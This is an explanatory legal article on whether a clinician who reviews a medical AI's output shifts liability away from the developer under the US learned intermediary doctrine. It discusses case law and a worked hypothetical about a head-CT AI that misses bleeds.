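# Does a human reviewer between an AI and a patient shift legal responsibility?

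## The learned intermediary rule and the reasons courts give for it

In United States law, a company that makes prescription drugs or medical devices can usually meet its duty to warn about their risks by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Courts call this the learned intermediary doctrine because the doctor is a trained person who stands between the maker and the patient. Judges developed it for prescription drugs and later extended it to pacemakers, heart valves and other devices. Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans and check prescriptions, often with a clinician who reviews the output before it affects anyone. If that clinician counts as a learned intermediary, the AI's developer may have the same protection as a drug maker.

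The learned intermediary rule concerns warnings, so a reviewer's involvement can block an injured patient's claim that the developer failed to warn them. The rule does not directly answer a claim that the software itself was dangerous. How far it protects AI developers is largely untested in court, and commentators are cautious. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, say only that the rule "may still shield" a developer whose software works behind a physician. *Beyond Automation* (2026), an article on medical responsibility, treats the rule as a useful analogy but expresses doubt that it transfers directly.

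### Assistive AI, autonomous AI and an invented case

AI is assistive when a clinician has the task of judging its output before acting on it. It is autonomous when the output takes effect without a clinician judging the individual case. The same program can be either, depending on the workflow around it. An AI that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to examine is assistive. If the hospital lets the same AI file normal-looking scans without a radiologist reading them, it is autonomous for those scans. In *Shifting Liability*, the law firm Crowell & Moring warns device companies that they could lose the learned intermediary defence over a similar use, pre-screening images to find normal ones that need no physician's review.

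Systems where a clinician signs everything but examines very little fall between the two. The invented case used throughout the following sections involves such a system.

A hospital takes 20,000 CT scans of the head a year, and 400 of them show a bleed. An AI system from an outside developer either flags or clears each scan. It misses 5% of the bleeds, or 20 a year. A radiologist must sign every cleared scan and has ten seconds for each. The radiologist is an independent contractor rather than a hospital employee, which affects who pays. One of the 20 patients goes home with an undetected bleed and suffers $2 million in damage.

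The AI flags at least the 380 bleeds it catches, so it clears at most 19,620 scans. At ten seconds each, the radiologist spends about 54 hours a year signing them. The 20 missed bleeds are among those scans, roughly one in every 980 if the AI raises no false alarms. On paper the system is assistive, since the radiologist signs every cleared scan before it goes out.

### What the patient would have to prove

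The patient's claims belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which a court can order compensation. A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by doing less than it required, that the breach caused the injury, and that the patient suffered damage. Here, the patient could prove causation by showing, for instance, that a doctor who knew of the bleed would have treated it in time. The damage is the $2 million. If any of the four elements is missing, the claim fails.

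The patient has two main claims against the developer, both in product liability, the part of tort law that deals with dangerous products. In a claim for failure to warn, the patient argues that the product caused harm because its maker did not disclose a risk it knew or should have known about. For example, the developer may have known from its own tests that the AI does badly on small bleeds and not disclosed this. In a claim for design defect, the patient argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous whatever warnings came with it. For example, the developer might have set the threshold for clearing a scan too low when a safer setting with few drawbacks was available.

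The other two claims, malpractice and lack of informed consent, are against clinicians. Malpractice is negligence by a clinician. Courts judge it against the standard of care, which is what a reasonable clinician in the same specialty would have done. The patient would ask whether a reasonable radiologist signs off a head scan after ten seconds. Informed consent requires a doctor to tell the patient, before treatment, about the risks that matter to the decision to accept or refuse it. This duty is central when a doctor prescribes a drug. A radiologist who reads scans in another room seldom has that conversation, so informed consent is probably the weakest of the four claims in the invented case.

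Under the learned intermediary doctrine, once the maker has adequately warned the doctor, the doctor becomes responsible for informing the patient. Etkin and Joralemon point out that patients enforce the doctor's duty through malpractice and informed consent law, not product liability.

### Sterling Drug v. Cornish

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish*, a case the manufacturer lost in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Later courts usually cite the decision as 1966, although one published copy is dated 5 January 1967. Maxine Cornish, a fifty-year-old Kansas woman, had taken the arthritis drug Aralen every day for about four years from November 1958. Its active ingredient, chloroquine phosphate, destroys cells in the retina in a small percentage of users, including Cornish, who suffered extensive and permanent loss of sight. A jury awarded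 her $110,000, the trial court cut the award to $80,000, and the appeals court upheld the reduced judgment.

Much of the dispute was over timing. The first medical article on the eye damage appeared in Britain in October 1959, when Cornish had been on the drug for almost a year. In 1960 the company added the risk to the "product card" that its sales representatives gave doctors for reference. It did not write to all doctors to warn them until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking Aralen. The court thought a jury could reasonably find that doctors did not regularly consult the cards and might never notice a change in them. The jury was therefore entitled to find that the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn, even though the card mentioned the risk.

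The company argued that it owed no warning to the few people with an unusual sensitivity. Earlier courts had accepted that argument for cosmetics sold over the counter, partly because a label warning allergic people away is useless to someone who does not know of the allergy. The appeals court answered that prescription drugs are different because a doctor stands between the company and the patient. A doctor who knows the side effect and its early symptoms can watch for them, and then there is "an excellent chance that injury to the patient can be avoided". The intermediary thus entered the law as a reason the company should have given a warning, since the doctor could have acted on it.

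The company also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court rejected this argument. It held that the company was "liable regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done" if it had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn them, and not liable if it had made those efforts. Later courts relied mainly on the second part of this rule, that reasonable efforts to warn the doctors protect the company from liability.

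The idea predates the name "learned intermediary." *Oral Contraceptives* (1986), a note in the *Indiana Law Review*, traces it to *Love v. Wolf*, a 1964 California appeal over an antibiotic, and remarks that the discussion in *Sterling* was only one paragraph long. Justice Cooper, writing for the Kentucky Supreme Court in *Larkin v. Pfizer, Inc.* (2004), traces it further back, to a 1948 New York case. In that case, a physician had prescribed two suppositories a day for a thirteen-month-old child when the proper dose was half of one. The court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer, which had made representations to physicians but not to the family.

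### The rule as courts now state it

The standard modern wording is section 6(d)(1) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements as summaries of the law. They are not binding until a court adopts them, as Kentucky's did with section 6(d) in *Larkin*. Under section 6(d)(1), a prescription drug or medical device is not reasonably safe if its maker fails to give prescribers and other clinicians "in a position to reduce the risks of harm" reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. The quoted words will matter for AI because they describe a provider who can act on the warning, and a signature alone does not prove that. Courts also recognise exceptions where the provider has little part in the decision.

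In *Larkin*, the rule favoured the manufacturers. Robert Larkin's doctor gave him sample tablets of an antibiotic and prescribed an anti-inflammatory drug. Larkin developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which the skin blisters and peels, and he has needed a wheelchair ever since. The makers of both drugs had listed the condition in their literature for physicians. The doctor knew of the risk but had not mentioned it, explaining that there was no time to go through every possible reaction. Larkin and his wife sued the two companies but not the doctor. A federal appeals court asked whether the doctrine applied in Kentucky. Cooper and three colleagues answered yes, and three justices dissented. Under the doctrine, an adequate warning to the physician relieves the manufacturer of the duty to warn the patient, whether or not the physician passes it on.

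The cases came out differently because Larkin's doctor had an effective warning and Cornish's doctors did not, though neither patient heard about the risk in advance. Larkin's lawyers objected that the doctrine would immunise drug companies. Cooper rejected this because the manufacturer still has a duty to warn, and the rule only determines whom it must warn. A company that warns the doctor inadequately is directly liable to the patient for the resulting harm. California's highest court agreed in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, where Justice Groban (2024) wrote that the doctrine does not make manufacturers immune from the general duty of care they owe patients.

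A good warning also does not excuse a badly made product. The traditional protection for drugs that cannot be made entirely safe, which Kentucky had adopted long before *Larkin*, covers only drugs that are both properly prepared and properly labelled. In *Sterling*, nobody alleged that the company had manufactured Aralen defectively, and the case concerned only what doctors had been told. The two complaints are harder to separate with AI. A missed bleed may come from a weakness the developer should have disclosed or from one it should have fixed, and a patient's lawyer will probably plead both.

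### How widely courts accept it

Justice Owens (2022), in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*, wrote for the Washington Supreme Court that every state has adopted the doctrine "in some iteration". That is right, but the support is weaker in some states. A tally kept by Bexis, a blogger on the defence side of drug and device litigation, lists 36 states and the District of Columbia where the legislature or the highest court has adopted the rule for prescription medical products, and four more where an intermediate appeals court has done so. In the other ten states, the listed support for such products comes mainly from federal judges predicting what the state's own courts would hold. A developer sued in one of those ten states would be relying on such a prediction and would also have to persuade the court to extend the rule to software.

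The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals was the only high court to decline to adopt the doctrine. In 2007, it held that drug manufacturers have the same duty to warn consumers as any other manufacturer. The state legislature overturned that decision with a statute that took effect in May 2016.

Courts extended the rule to medical devices fairly smoothly. A state-by-state survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *One headcount to learned intermediary rule them all*, cites decisions on implants, an intrauterine device and a machine for electroconvulsive therapy. The firm wrote it to help defence lawyers and urges them to argue for the rule where a state has no precedent. Federal regulators treat many medical AI systems as devices, so a judge may see little difference between a pacemaker and a scan-reading program, though the two differ more when one considers what the doctor contributes in each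 case.

Canada's version of the rule has a stricter condition. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a manufacturer discharges its duty to the patient only when the intermediary's knowledge approximates its own. The court held a maker of breast implants liable to a woman whose implant had ruptured. The company had received 78 reports of unexplained ruptures from doctors between 1976 and 1984 and had been slow to tell the profession. An AI developer would find this condition hard to meet, because it has the test results and the error logs from every hospital it supplies, while a radiologist has only the scans from one hospital.

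### Why the doctor and not the patient

The reason courts give most often is that doctors understand the risks and patients mostly do not. Prescription drugs are complicated, their effects vary, and technical warnings take training to understand. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article on AI and misdiagnosis, objects that generative AI reverses this advantage, because when a language model produces a fluent chain of fabricated evidence, the clinician is less able than the developer to detect the failure under ordinary working conditions. The objection is strong for that kind of system. It is weaker for the invented case, because the radiologist knows how to find a bleed on a scan but lacks the time.

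Doctors also know their patients. A drug's maker can describe its effects across thousands of users, and the doctor uses that information to decide what is right for one patient, considering the patient's history and other medicines. Cooper calls the doctor's superior position and independent medical decision the "best rationale" for the rule. *Sterling* shows how a warning helps a doctor in that position, since a doctor told about retinal damage could have examined Cornish's eyes.

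The comparison with AI is weakest here, at least when the warning is just an error rate. If the developer tells the radiologist that the system misses 5% of bleeds, the radiologist knows that about one cleared scan in 980 is wrong, but not which one. There is no early symptom to watch for, and the only way to act on the warning is to read the scans properly, which is the work the hospital bought the AI to save. A narrower warning, such as that the system tends to miss thin bleeds along the skull, would be more useful because even a hurried reader could look there first.

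Another reason is the doctor's control over access. Reed Smith quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's reasoning in a 1989 case about an intrauterine device that a patient cannot get a prescription product unless a physician orders it, and that the patient expects the physician to use independent judgment in doing so. The maker can therefore count on a doctor being involved with every patient. In the invented case, the required signature similarly means that every cleared scan goes through the radiologist. But a prescribing doctor can choose a different drug, while the radiologist works with the AI the hospital chose and the ten seconds it set. *Beyond Automation* makes the general point that meaningful oversight of AI can depend on organisational and technical arrangements beyond the clinician's control.

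The last reason is that doctors can explain the risks to patients. Courts have long said that manufacturers have no practical way to reach each patient, and that a patient given the full list of side effects might be frightened into refusing a worthwhile treatment. *Oral Contraceptives* describes the worry that someone will read the leaflet alone at home, stop the medicine and go for months without telling the doctor. The note also points out that the argument about reaching patients dates from before magazines and television carried much medical information. A direct warning would have done the patient in the invented case very little good, because someone with a possible brain bleed cannot check the AI's reading of a head scan and depends entirely on what the radiologist does with the warning.

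The learned intermediary rule assumes that doctors exercise independent judgment, and courts have been reluctant to reconsider that assumption. In a Washington State case, David Dearinger, who said he had a stroke less than two hours after taking the drug Cialis, argued that short appointments and television advertising had eroded doctors' independence. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers supported him, citing two medical journal articles on how advertising affects prescribing. Owens rejected the argument, holding that "by law we can presume" independent judgment because state law allows physicians to prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose and subjects them to discipline for negligence.

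An AI developer would want courts to apply that presumption to the radiologist. The argument has some basis, since the disciplinary rules would also apply to a careless radiologist. But Dearinger challenged the judgment of doctors in general, with evidence the court found weak, while the patient in the hypothetical case can point to one radiologist and the ten-second limit the hospital set for the job.

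## Which claims against an AI developer a human reviewer can block

The presumption that doctors exercise independent judgment helps a developer mainly against claims about warnings. A lawyer therefore has to sort the patient's claims first, because a reviewer's involvement may defeat one and barely affect another. The patient can bring some claims only if the law treats the software as a product.

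### Whether software is a product

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injury it causes even if the company took reasonable care. This rule generally applies to products and not to services, so someone injured by a service normally has to prove negligence. For a patient harmed by medical AI, that could require evidence about how the developer trained and tested the system, most of which the developer holds. Under strict liability the patient must still prove a defect, but the claim depends more on the system than on the developer's conduct.

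Courts have traditionally been reluctant to call software a product because it is intangible, customers often license it instead of buying it, and its failures can look more like poor service than a manufacturing flaw. Jamie Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer writing in 2026 for lawyers who defend companies, thinks this reluctance is weakening and finds three approaches in recent decisions.

Some courts ask whether each feature that the plaintiff calls defective resembles something tangible. A federal court in California did this in 2023, in litigation over teenagers' addiction to social media, and allowed design claims about features such as parental controls. Other courts consider the app as a whole. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a Florida case about a dating app, the reasoning was that the company had designed, mass-marketed and profited from the app. Lanphear objects that books and newspapers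 also fit this description. The decision is also weak authority because it was a recommendation that the district judge had not adopted when the parties ended the lawsuit. Other courts separate content from the medium that delivers it, and allow claims about how the software works but not about the ideas or information in it.

A scan-reading AI would probably count as a product under the feature-by-feature and whole-app approaches. The patient could compare the threshold for clearing a scan to the alarm setting on a heart monitor, and the developer sells the whole system. The developer has a stronger argument where courts separate content from medium, since it can describe "no bleed found" as information. The patient would answer that the fault is in the threshold and the training, which are design choices.

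In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known AI case on this question, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to AI characters. She filed the suit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the app was a service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida held that it was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. That theory could matter to developers of general-purpose models that other firms build into medical software.

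The court ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

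AI companies still dispute that their systems are products. In California lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI has described it as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review, which treats the question as unsettled. Legislators may settle it, since the proposed federal AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products and a new European Union directive already does.

A medical AI developer that persuades a judge that its AI is a service rather than a product would avoid strict liability, but it might then struggle to claim the learned intermediary rule, a protection designed for product makers. It would also still face ordinary negligence claims, which do not require a product.

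### Failure to warn and design defect

A human reviewer matters most in failure-to-warn claims. Where the learned intermediary rule applies, it blocks such a claim if the developer adequately warned the reviewer.

A design claim does not depend on who received a warning. In many states, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another common test, risk-utility, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and plaintiffs often try to meet this test by pointing to a safer alternative. A reviewer cannot block a design claim outright but can weaken it. The developer can argue that a system built for a doctor to check is reasonably safe with an error rate that would be unacceptable in an autonomous one. It can also argue that the reviewer's mistake, not the design, caused the injury. Lanphear thinks causation may be the strongest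 defence for developers of AI health tools.

*Lowe v. Cerner* tested the causation argument on hospital software that did not use AI. In April 2016, Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea, had his gall bladder removed at Virginia Hospital Center. His surgeon, Dr Booth, wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously after the operation, with an alarm if it fell. She ordered this in Cerner's software at 4:34 p.m., choosing "daily" and "once" from drop-down menus. Selecting "once" set the start time to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had based on its pharmacy's schedule.

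The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that feature. The true start time appeared on a later list, where the order was the last of 30. Booth approved all 30 together without noticing the time. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or bathe independently.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer and separately sued Cerner for $50 million, alleging negligent design and failure to warn. In 2020 the trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial. One of its reasons was that Lowe's experts had not ruled out the hospital, the surgeon or the nurses as the cause. Writing for defence lawyers about the ruling, Yeary (2020) stated the principle that a choice the doctor makes after the sale is not a defect for which the manufacturer is liable.

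In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), two of three Fourth Circuit judges overturned that ruling and sent both claims back for trial. Judge Keenan wrote that an injury can have several causes under Virginia law, so Lowe did not have to rule out the others. Cerner could avoid liability by proving that someone else's negligence had entirely displaced its own, but it would have to show that it had not contributed to the injury "in the slightest degree".

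The majority thought a jury could find two design defects: the misleading start time and the option to approve a long list of orders without viewing each one. Lowe's experts had tied both to published usability standards for health records. Cerner's software was government-certified for safety-enhanced design, but this did not defeat the claim, because Virginia law also let Lowe rely on industry standards and reasonable consumer expectations.

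The warning claim survived because of an earlier complaint. In 2009, a doctor at another hospital had reported that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day, and Cerner had responded by showing the start time in a brighter colour on that hospital's system. A jury could conclude that Cerner knew of the danger and that Booth would have corrected the order if the company had warned her. The judges asked whether Cerner had warned the hospital and the doctor, not the patient. They did not rely on the learned intermediary rule, but it would have led them to a similar question.

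Judge Wilkinson dissented, calling it a "many hands" case in which the hospital staff were much closer to the injury than Cerner. Booth had missed a start time that the software displayed correctly on its summary screen. The staff had skipped a check of Taylor's vital signs and not acted on the anaesthetist's separate order for the same monitoring. They had used the software for six years without such an accident. An AI developer would make a similar argument about a radiologist who had the scan on the screen and signed the report anyway.

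The majority's answer is useful to patients because it treated the ease of approving unseen orders as a possible defect in the software. A patient could make the same argument about an AI system that lets a radiologist sign a scan without opening it. But the decision is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent even in the Fourth Circuit, and it applied only Virginia law. It also did not find that Cerner was liable. Kaplan and Pallier (2025) reported in *Liability Risk For AI In Medical Devices Demands Greater Care* that there was still no final judgment by January 2025.

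### Negligence and fraud in Sampson v. HeartWise

Negligence claims against a software company depend partly on what the company undertook to do. If it agreed to supply a tool and the doctors agreed to interpret the results, a court may hold that a careless interpretation is the doctors' responsibility alone. The Alabama Supreme Court did so in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), another case about medical software that the court did not describe as AI.

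In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father in December 2014. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff gave him all the programme's tests, including an ultrasound of his left ventricle, and sent the measurements to HeartWise. HeartWise staff entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. HeartWise did not have a doctor check the report before sending it back to the clinic.

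The report described the ultrasound measurements as normal. On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson, who was advised to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. He collapsed and died seventeen days later. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

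Dr Saylor, one of the clinic's two owners, had read Sampson's electrocardiogram and reviewed the HeartWise report. But he testified that "no one interpreted" the ultrasound film before Sampson died. He also believed the clinic had not sent the images to HeartWise. HeartWise had therefore worked only from measurements, and the doctors who had the film had relied on a report about them.

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The Alabama Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Mendheim, upheld that ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise. Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise was responsible for supplying the software, entering the data correctly and returning the report.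 The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. Nobody had interpreted the film, but that did not make HeartWise responsible for interpreting it.

But Mendheim accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software. Alicia Sampson, though, had not alleged a mistake in either. She accused HeartWise of failing to diagnose her husband, misreading his tests and failing to refer him to a cardiologist.

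She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not made that claim in her complaint and her experts had not supported it. Her cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it, but he said expressly that he was not criticising HeartWise. Mendheim added that the alleged errors were errors of medical care. Alabama has a separate statute for such claims, and both sides agreed that it did not cover HeartWise.

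The Alabama Supreme Court, however, sent the fraud claim against HeartWise back to the trial court. To prove fraud in Alabama, a plaintiff must show a false statement about an important fact, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting harm. HeartWise advertised a "comprehensive screening" for heart problems, and Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website together before booking. Although parts of her evidence suggested otherwise, the court held that a jury could conclude that the website had helped persuade Sampson to go. HeartWise had not argued in the trial court that its statements were true or that they had not caused his death, so the Supreme Court did not decide either point.

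Justice Cook disagreed about the fraud claim. He noted that Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister, and had not ticked the box for the internet. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw the sign and brochure in its waiting room only after he arrived for the tests. The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors also went back to the trial court, because those defendants had never asked for judgment on them.

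*Sampson* did not clear the developer of liability on the ground that doctors had the last word, though it is easy to misread that way. Kaplan and Pallier attribute the negligence ruling to the licensing agreement without mentioning that the plaintiff had failed to plead or prove bad design or inaccurate protocols. They mention the revived fraud claim only in a footnote. The court never mentioned the learned intermediary doctrine, so the case is not a precedent for extending it to software.

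*Sampson* and *Lowe* differ largely because of what each plaintiff pleaded. Alicia Sampson blamed the software company for medical decisions that belonged to doctors. Ruby Lowe identified two features of the software, and her experts explained how those features had misled a doctor. A clinician had missed something important in both cases, but only Lowe had evidence linking the mistake to the software's design.

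The doctors' role was not a defense to the fraud claim because HeartWise had advertised directly to patients. A developer that promotes its AI to the public risks a similar claim even if a clinician reviews every result.

### When federal law blocks the claims

Federal law can block claims that a human reviewer cannot block, including claims about design, through what is called preemption. A 1976 federal statute on medical devices prevents states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The US Supreme Court applied the statute in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Kaplan and Pallier explain that the statute's effect depends on how the device reached the market.

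Premarket approval is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most demanding route, typically used for the highest-risk devices. Because the agency has fully evaluated the device's safety and effectiveness, preemption blocks most state-law claims against the manufacturer. Premarket notification usually does not block state claims. It is a lighter process in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most medical AI devices have come through premarket notification, so their developers generally cannot rely on preemption. If only some parts of a device have premarket approval, the developer may be able to argue preemption only for those parts.

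Some software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside FDA device regulation, so its developer has no approval on which to base the defence. A patient might argue that the developer should have submitted the software for review. Lanphear warns that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce that requirement, although their lawyers may still cite the missing review when presenting their case to a jury.

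### Sorting the claims in the invented case

If the developer of the scan-reading AI used premarket notification, the patient's state-law claims can probably go ahead. Of those claims, the radiologist's involvement is most likely to block the one for failure to warn, provided the developer disclosed what it knew about the AI's weakness on small bleeds.

The fraud claim is weak for a different reason. The patient arrived with a possible brain bleed and almost certainly never saw the developer's marketing, so could not have relied on it. The hospital may have relied on it when choosing the AI, but *Sampson* does not settle whether a patient could base a fraud claim on the hospital's reliance. Cook noted that nobody in the case had alleged that a health professional relied on a false statement.

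Against a negligence claim, the developer would point to any licence term that leaves the final reading to the radiologist. *Sampson* suggests that such a term could defeat a claim that the developer itself misdiagnosed the patient. The comparison is imperfect, because HeartWise worked from measurements and probably never had the ultrasound images, whereas this AI examines the scan and reports whether it found a bleed. To avoid Alicia Sampson's difficulty, a careful lawyer would also allege that the developer trained, tested or set up the AI carelessly, and would find an expert to say so.

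The design claim is probably the patient's strongest. Suppose a more cautious setting would have cut missed bleeds from 20 a year to 10 but added 500 false alarms. At five minutes per scan, a radiologist would need about 42 hours a year to read the extra scans. One of the 20 missed bleeds led to a $2 million injury. At that rate, the cautious setting would prevent an average of $1 million in harm a year. A jury weighing risk against utility could easily decide that the developer should have used that setting.

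The developer would reply that it designed the AI on the assumption that a radiologist would read every cleared scan properly and catch most of the AI's misses, so the cautious setting would prevent much less than $1 million in harm. That argument is reasonable if the hospital introduced the ten-second limit without telling the developer. It is much weaker if the developer knew about the limit or had promoted the AI as a way to save radiologists time on cleared scans. The developer could also blame the radiologist for the injury, but under the Virginia rule in *Lowe* it would have to show that its own negligence had contributed nothing. That would be difficult if a jury had already found the setting careless, because the AI had cleared the scan and so made it subject to the ten-second limit.

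## Whether the developer's warning was adequate and would have changed anything

If a court extends the learned intermediary rule to medical AI, the rule protects the developer only if the clinician received an adequate warning. A patient who shows that the warning was inadequate must also prove causation, meaning that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Causation often depends on the doctor's sworn testimony. If the doctor ignored everything the developer sent, that testimony can be the developer's best evidence, because it suggests the doctor would have ignored a better warning too.

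### What an adequate warning contains

In California, a manufacturer must warn physicians about any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical community does not generally know, as Groban explained in *Himes*. It need not mention speculative risks or ones doctors already know about. Radiologists know that AI systems make mistakes, so a general warning about mistakes would do little for the developer. But they would not know that a particular system tends to miss thin bleeds along the skull unless the developer told them.

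Not knowing about a risk only partly excuses a developer for failing to warn about it. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known about the risk and warned of it. Strict liability also covers risks the manufacturer did not know about but could have discovered with the best scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that never tested its AI on thin bleeds could therefore still be liable for not warning about them.

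Courts have not yet decided what a warning about medical AI must contain, but the warnings device makers give offer some idea. Intuitive Surgical, which makes a surgical robot, advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index under 30 for prostate operations and to avoid anyone who had already had lower abdominal surgery. A surgeon can check both facts before operating. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be separate error rates for each type of patient and finding.

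An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 400 bleeds are thin, and the AI misses 16 of those and four of the other 300. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but it misses 16% of thin bleeds and just over 1% of the rest. A developer that disclosed only the 5% would have given an accurate figure but omitted the miss rate for thin bleeds, which the radiologist most needed to know.

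Error rates by patient group can be hard to produce. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, warns that developers often train AI on data that do not represent the population, and quotes an estimate that race and ethnicity are missing or wrong in more than 30 to 40 percent of records at most medical centres. A developer with such records should at least disclose that it could not measure how error rates differ by race and ethnicity. Error rates can also differ by age. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* cites an evaluation in which a general-purpose language model got about 83% of paediatric diagnostic cases wrong, much worse than the results reported for adults. Newer models may do far better, but a children's hospital would still want figures for children.

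The developer also has to update its warning as the product changes. An AI device may receive continuous updates, as UCLA Law points out. An update might halve the false alarms but make the system worse at finding bleeds in elderly patients, and a radiologist used to the old version would then be checking for the wrong errors. Sterling lost its case partly because it added a new risk to a product card that doctors might never look at again. A court could make the same finding against a developer that revises an online manual without telling doctors.

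Finally, clinicians need to know what a wrong output looks like. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* describes a hypothetical 82-year-old heart patient for whom a language model recommends the full dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, citing guideline text that does not exist. The drug's prescribing information calls for half that dose if a patient meets two of three criteria on age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. A warning that the system "may make errors" would not have helped the doctor much. It would have been more useful to warn that the system can invent guidelines and to instruct doctors to check doses against the prescribing information, which takes about a minute.

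### Average performance and the single case

Even detailed error rates describe groups of patients, but the radiologist has to decide about one scan. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, distinguishes between AI that works in general, AI that works where a hospital uses it, and AI that works "for the patient in the moment". Regulators can examine how the system performs in general, and a hospital can test it on its own patients. Judging whether it works for a particular patient falls largely to the clinician.

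The developer of the scan-reading AI may be able to identify which cleared scans are riskier, as well as give overall error rates. Systems like this usually compute a score for each scan and clear the scan if the score is below a threshold. The more cautious setting considered earlier would have flagged 510 extra scans, ten of them with bleeds. Suppose the developer keeps the original threshold but marks those 510 scans as cleared but close to it. About one in 51 of them contains a missed bleed, compared with about one in 980 of all cleared scans. Reading the 510 properly would again take about 42 hours a year, while doing the same for every cleared scan would take more than 1,600.

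The marks would give the radiologist a reason to stop at a particular scan, though ten bleeds would still be among the unmarked scans. A patient's lawyer could plead the lack of marks as a failure to warn, or as a design defect because the developer would have to change the software to show them.

### Whether clinicians know enough to use a warning

Some scholars doubt that better warnings would solve the problem, because clinicians may lack the knowledge the rule presumes. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) ties this doubt to federal regulation, arguing that the FDA has moved towards less rigorous review of devices and lacks expert knowledge of AI, so its review may do little to prevent injuries. Courts may nevertheless assume that the agency has dealt with safety and that an expert physician will catch any remaining problems. An injured patient can therefore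 lose in court even when neither safeguard worked. Tschider wants courts to examine how the FDA actually used its discretion before they give its decisions weight.

*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) explains that it is difficult or even impossible to understand how black-box software reached a result. This makes the clinician's position harder, because they can check the result but not the reasoning behind it.

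The objection in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that developers can detect a language model's failures better than clinicians can also applies here. The article calls applying the learned intermediary rule to opaque generative AI a "categorical mismatch". When such a model explains a recommendation, the explanation is itself generated text, not a record of how the model reached the recommendation. A citation may be genuine but not support the claim, and a single confident answer can hide a great deal of uncertainty. The article pays particular attention to paediatrics, where the danger is greater because children's doses depend on weight and development and children cannot question a mistake. However, the article is theoretical and uses invented cases to illustrate these failures.

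Defenders of the rule can reply that doctors also prescribe other treatments without understanding how they work. Nobody has fully explained how electroconvulsive therapy relieves depression, yet courts apply the rule to the machines that deliver it. Schweikart cites Vijay Pande's argument that human intelligence is a black box too, because people can give reasons for a conclusion but cannot explain the complex process behind it. An article in Innovations Magazine (2022) adds that AI does not make physicians passive or less "learned", and that they can still weigh a device's risks better than an untrained patient can.

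American courts usually compare the doctor's knowledge with the patient's. They do not require the doctor to know as much as the manufacturer, whereas Canada's highest court did require this in *Hollis*. The developer's superior knowledge is therefore mainly a reason to make it disclose more.

The reply is also right that a doctor can use a product safely without understanding its mechanism, but the doctor needs some way to notice when it is failing in a particular patient. A symptom or a blood test may reveal that a drug is failing, while what would reveal an AI's error depends on the task. A radiologist can find a bleed by looking at the scan, and the doctor in the apixaban example could have looked up the dose. Schweikart describes a harder case, Deep Patient, a system trained on data from about 700,000 people that predicted diseases, including liver cancer, from patterns no expert had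 pointed out to it. A doctor reading the same records might be unable to tell a good prediction from a bad one. Tschider's objection is much stronger for that kind of system than for the head scans.

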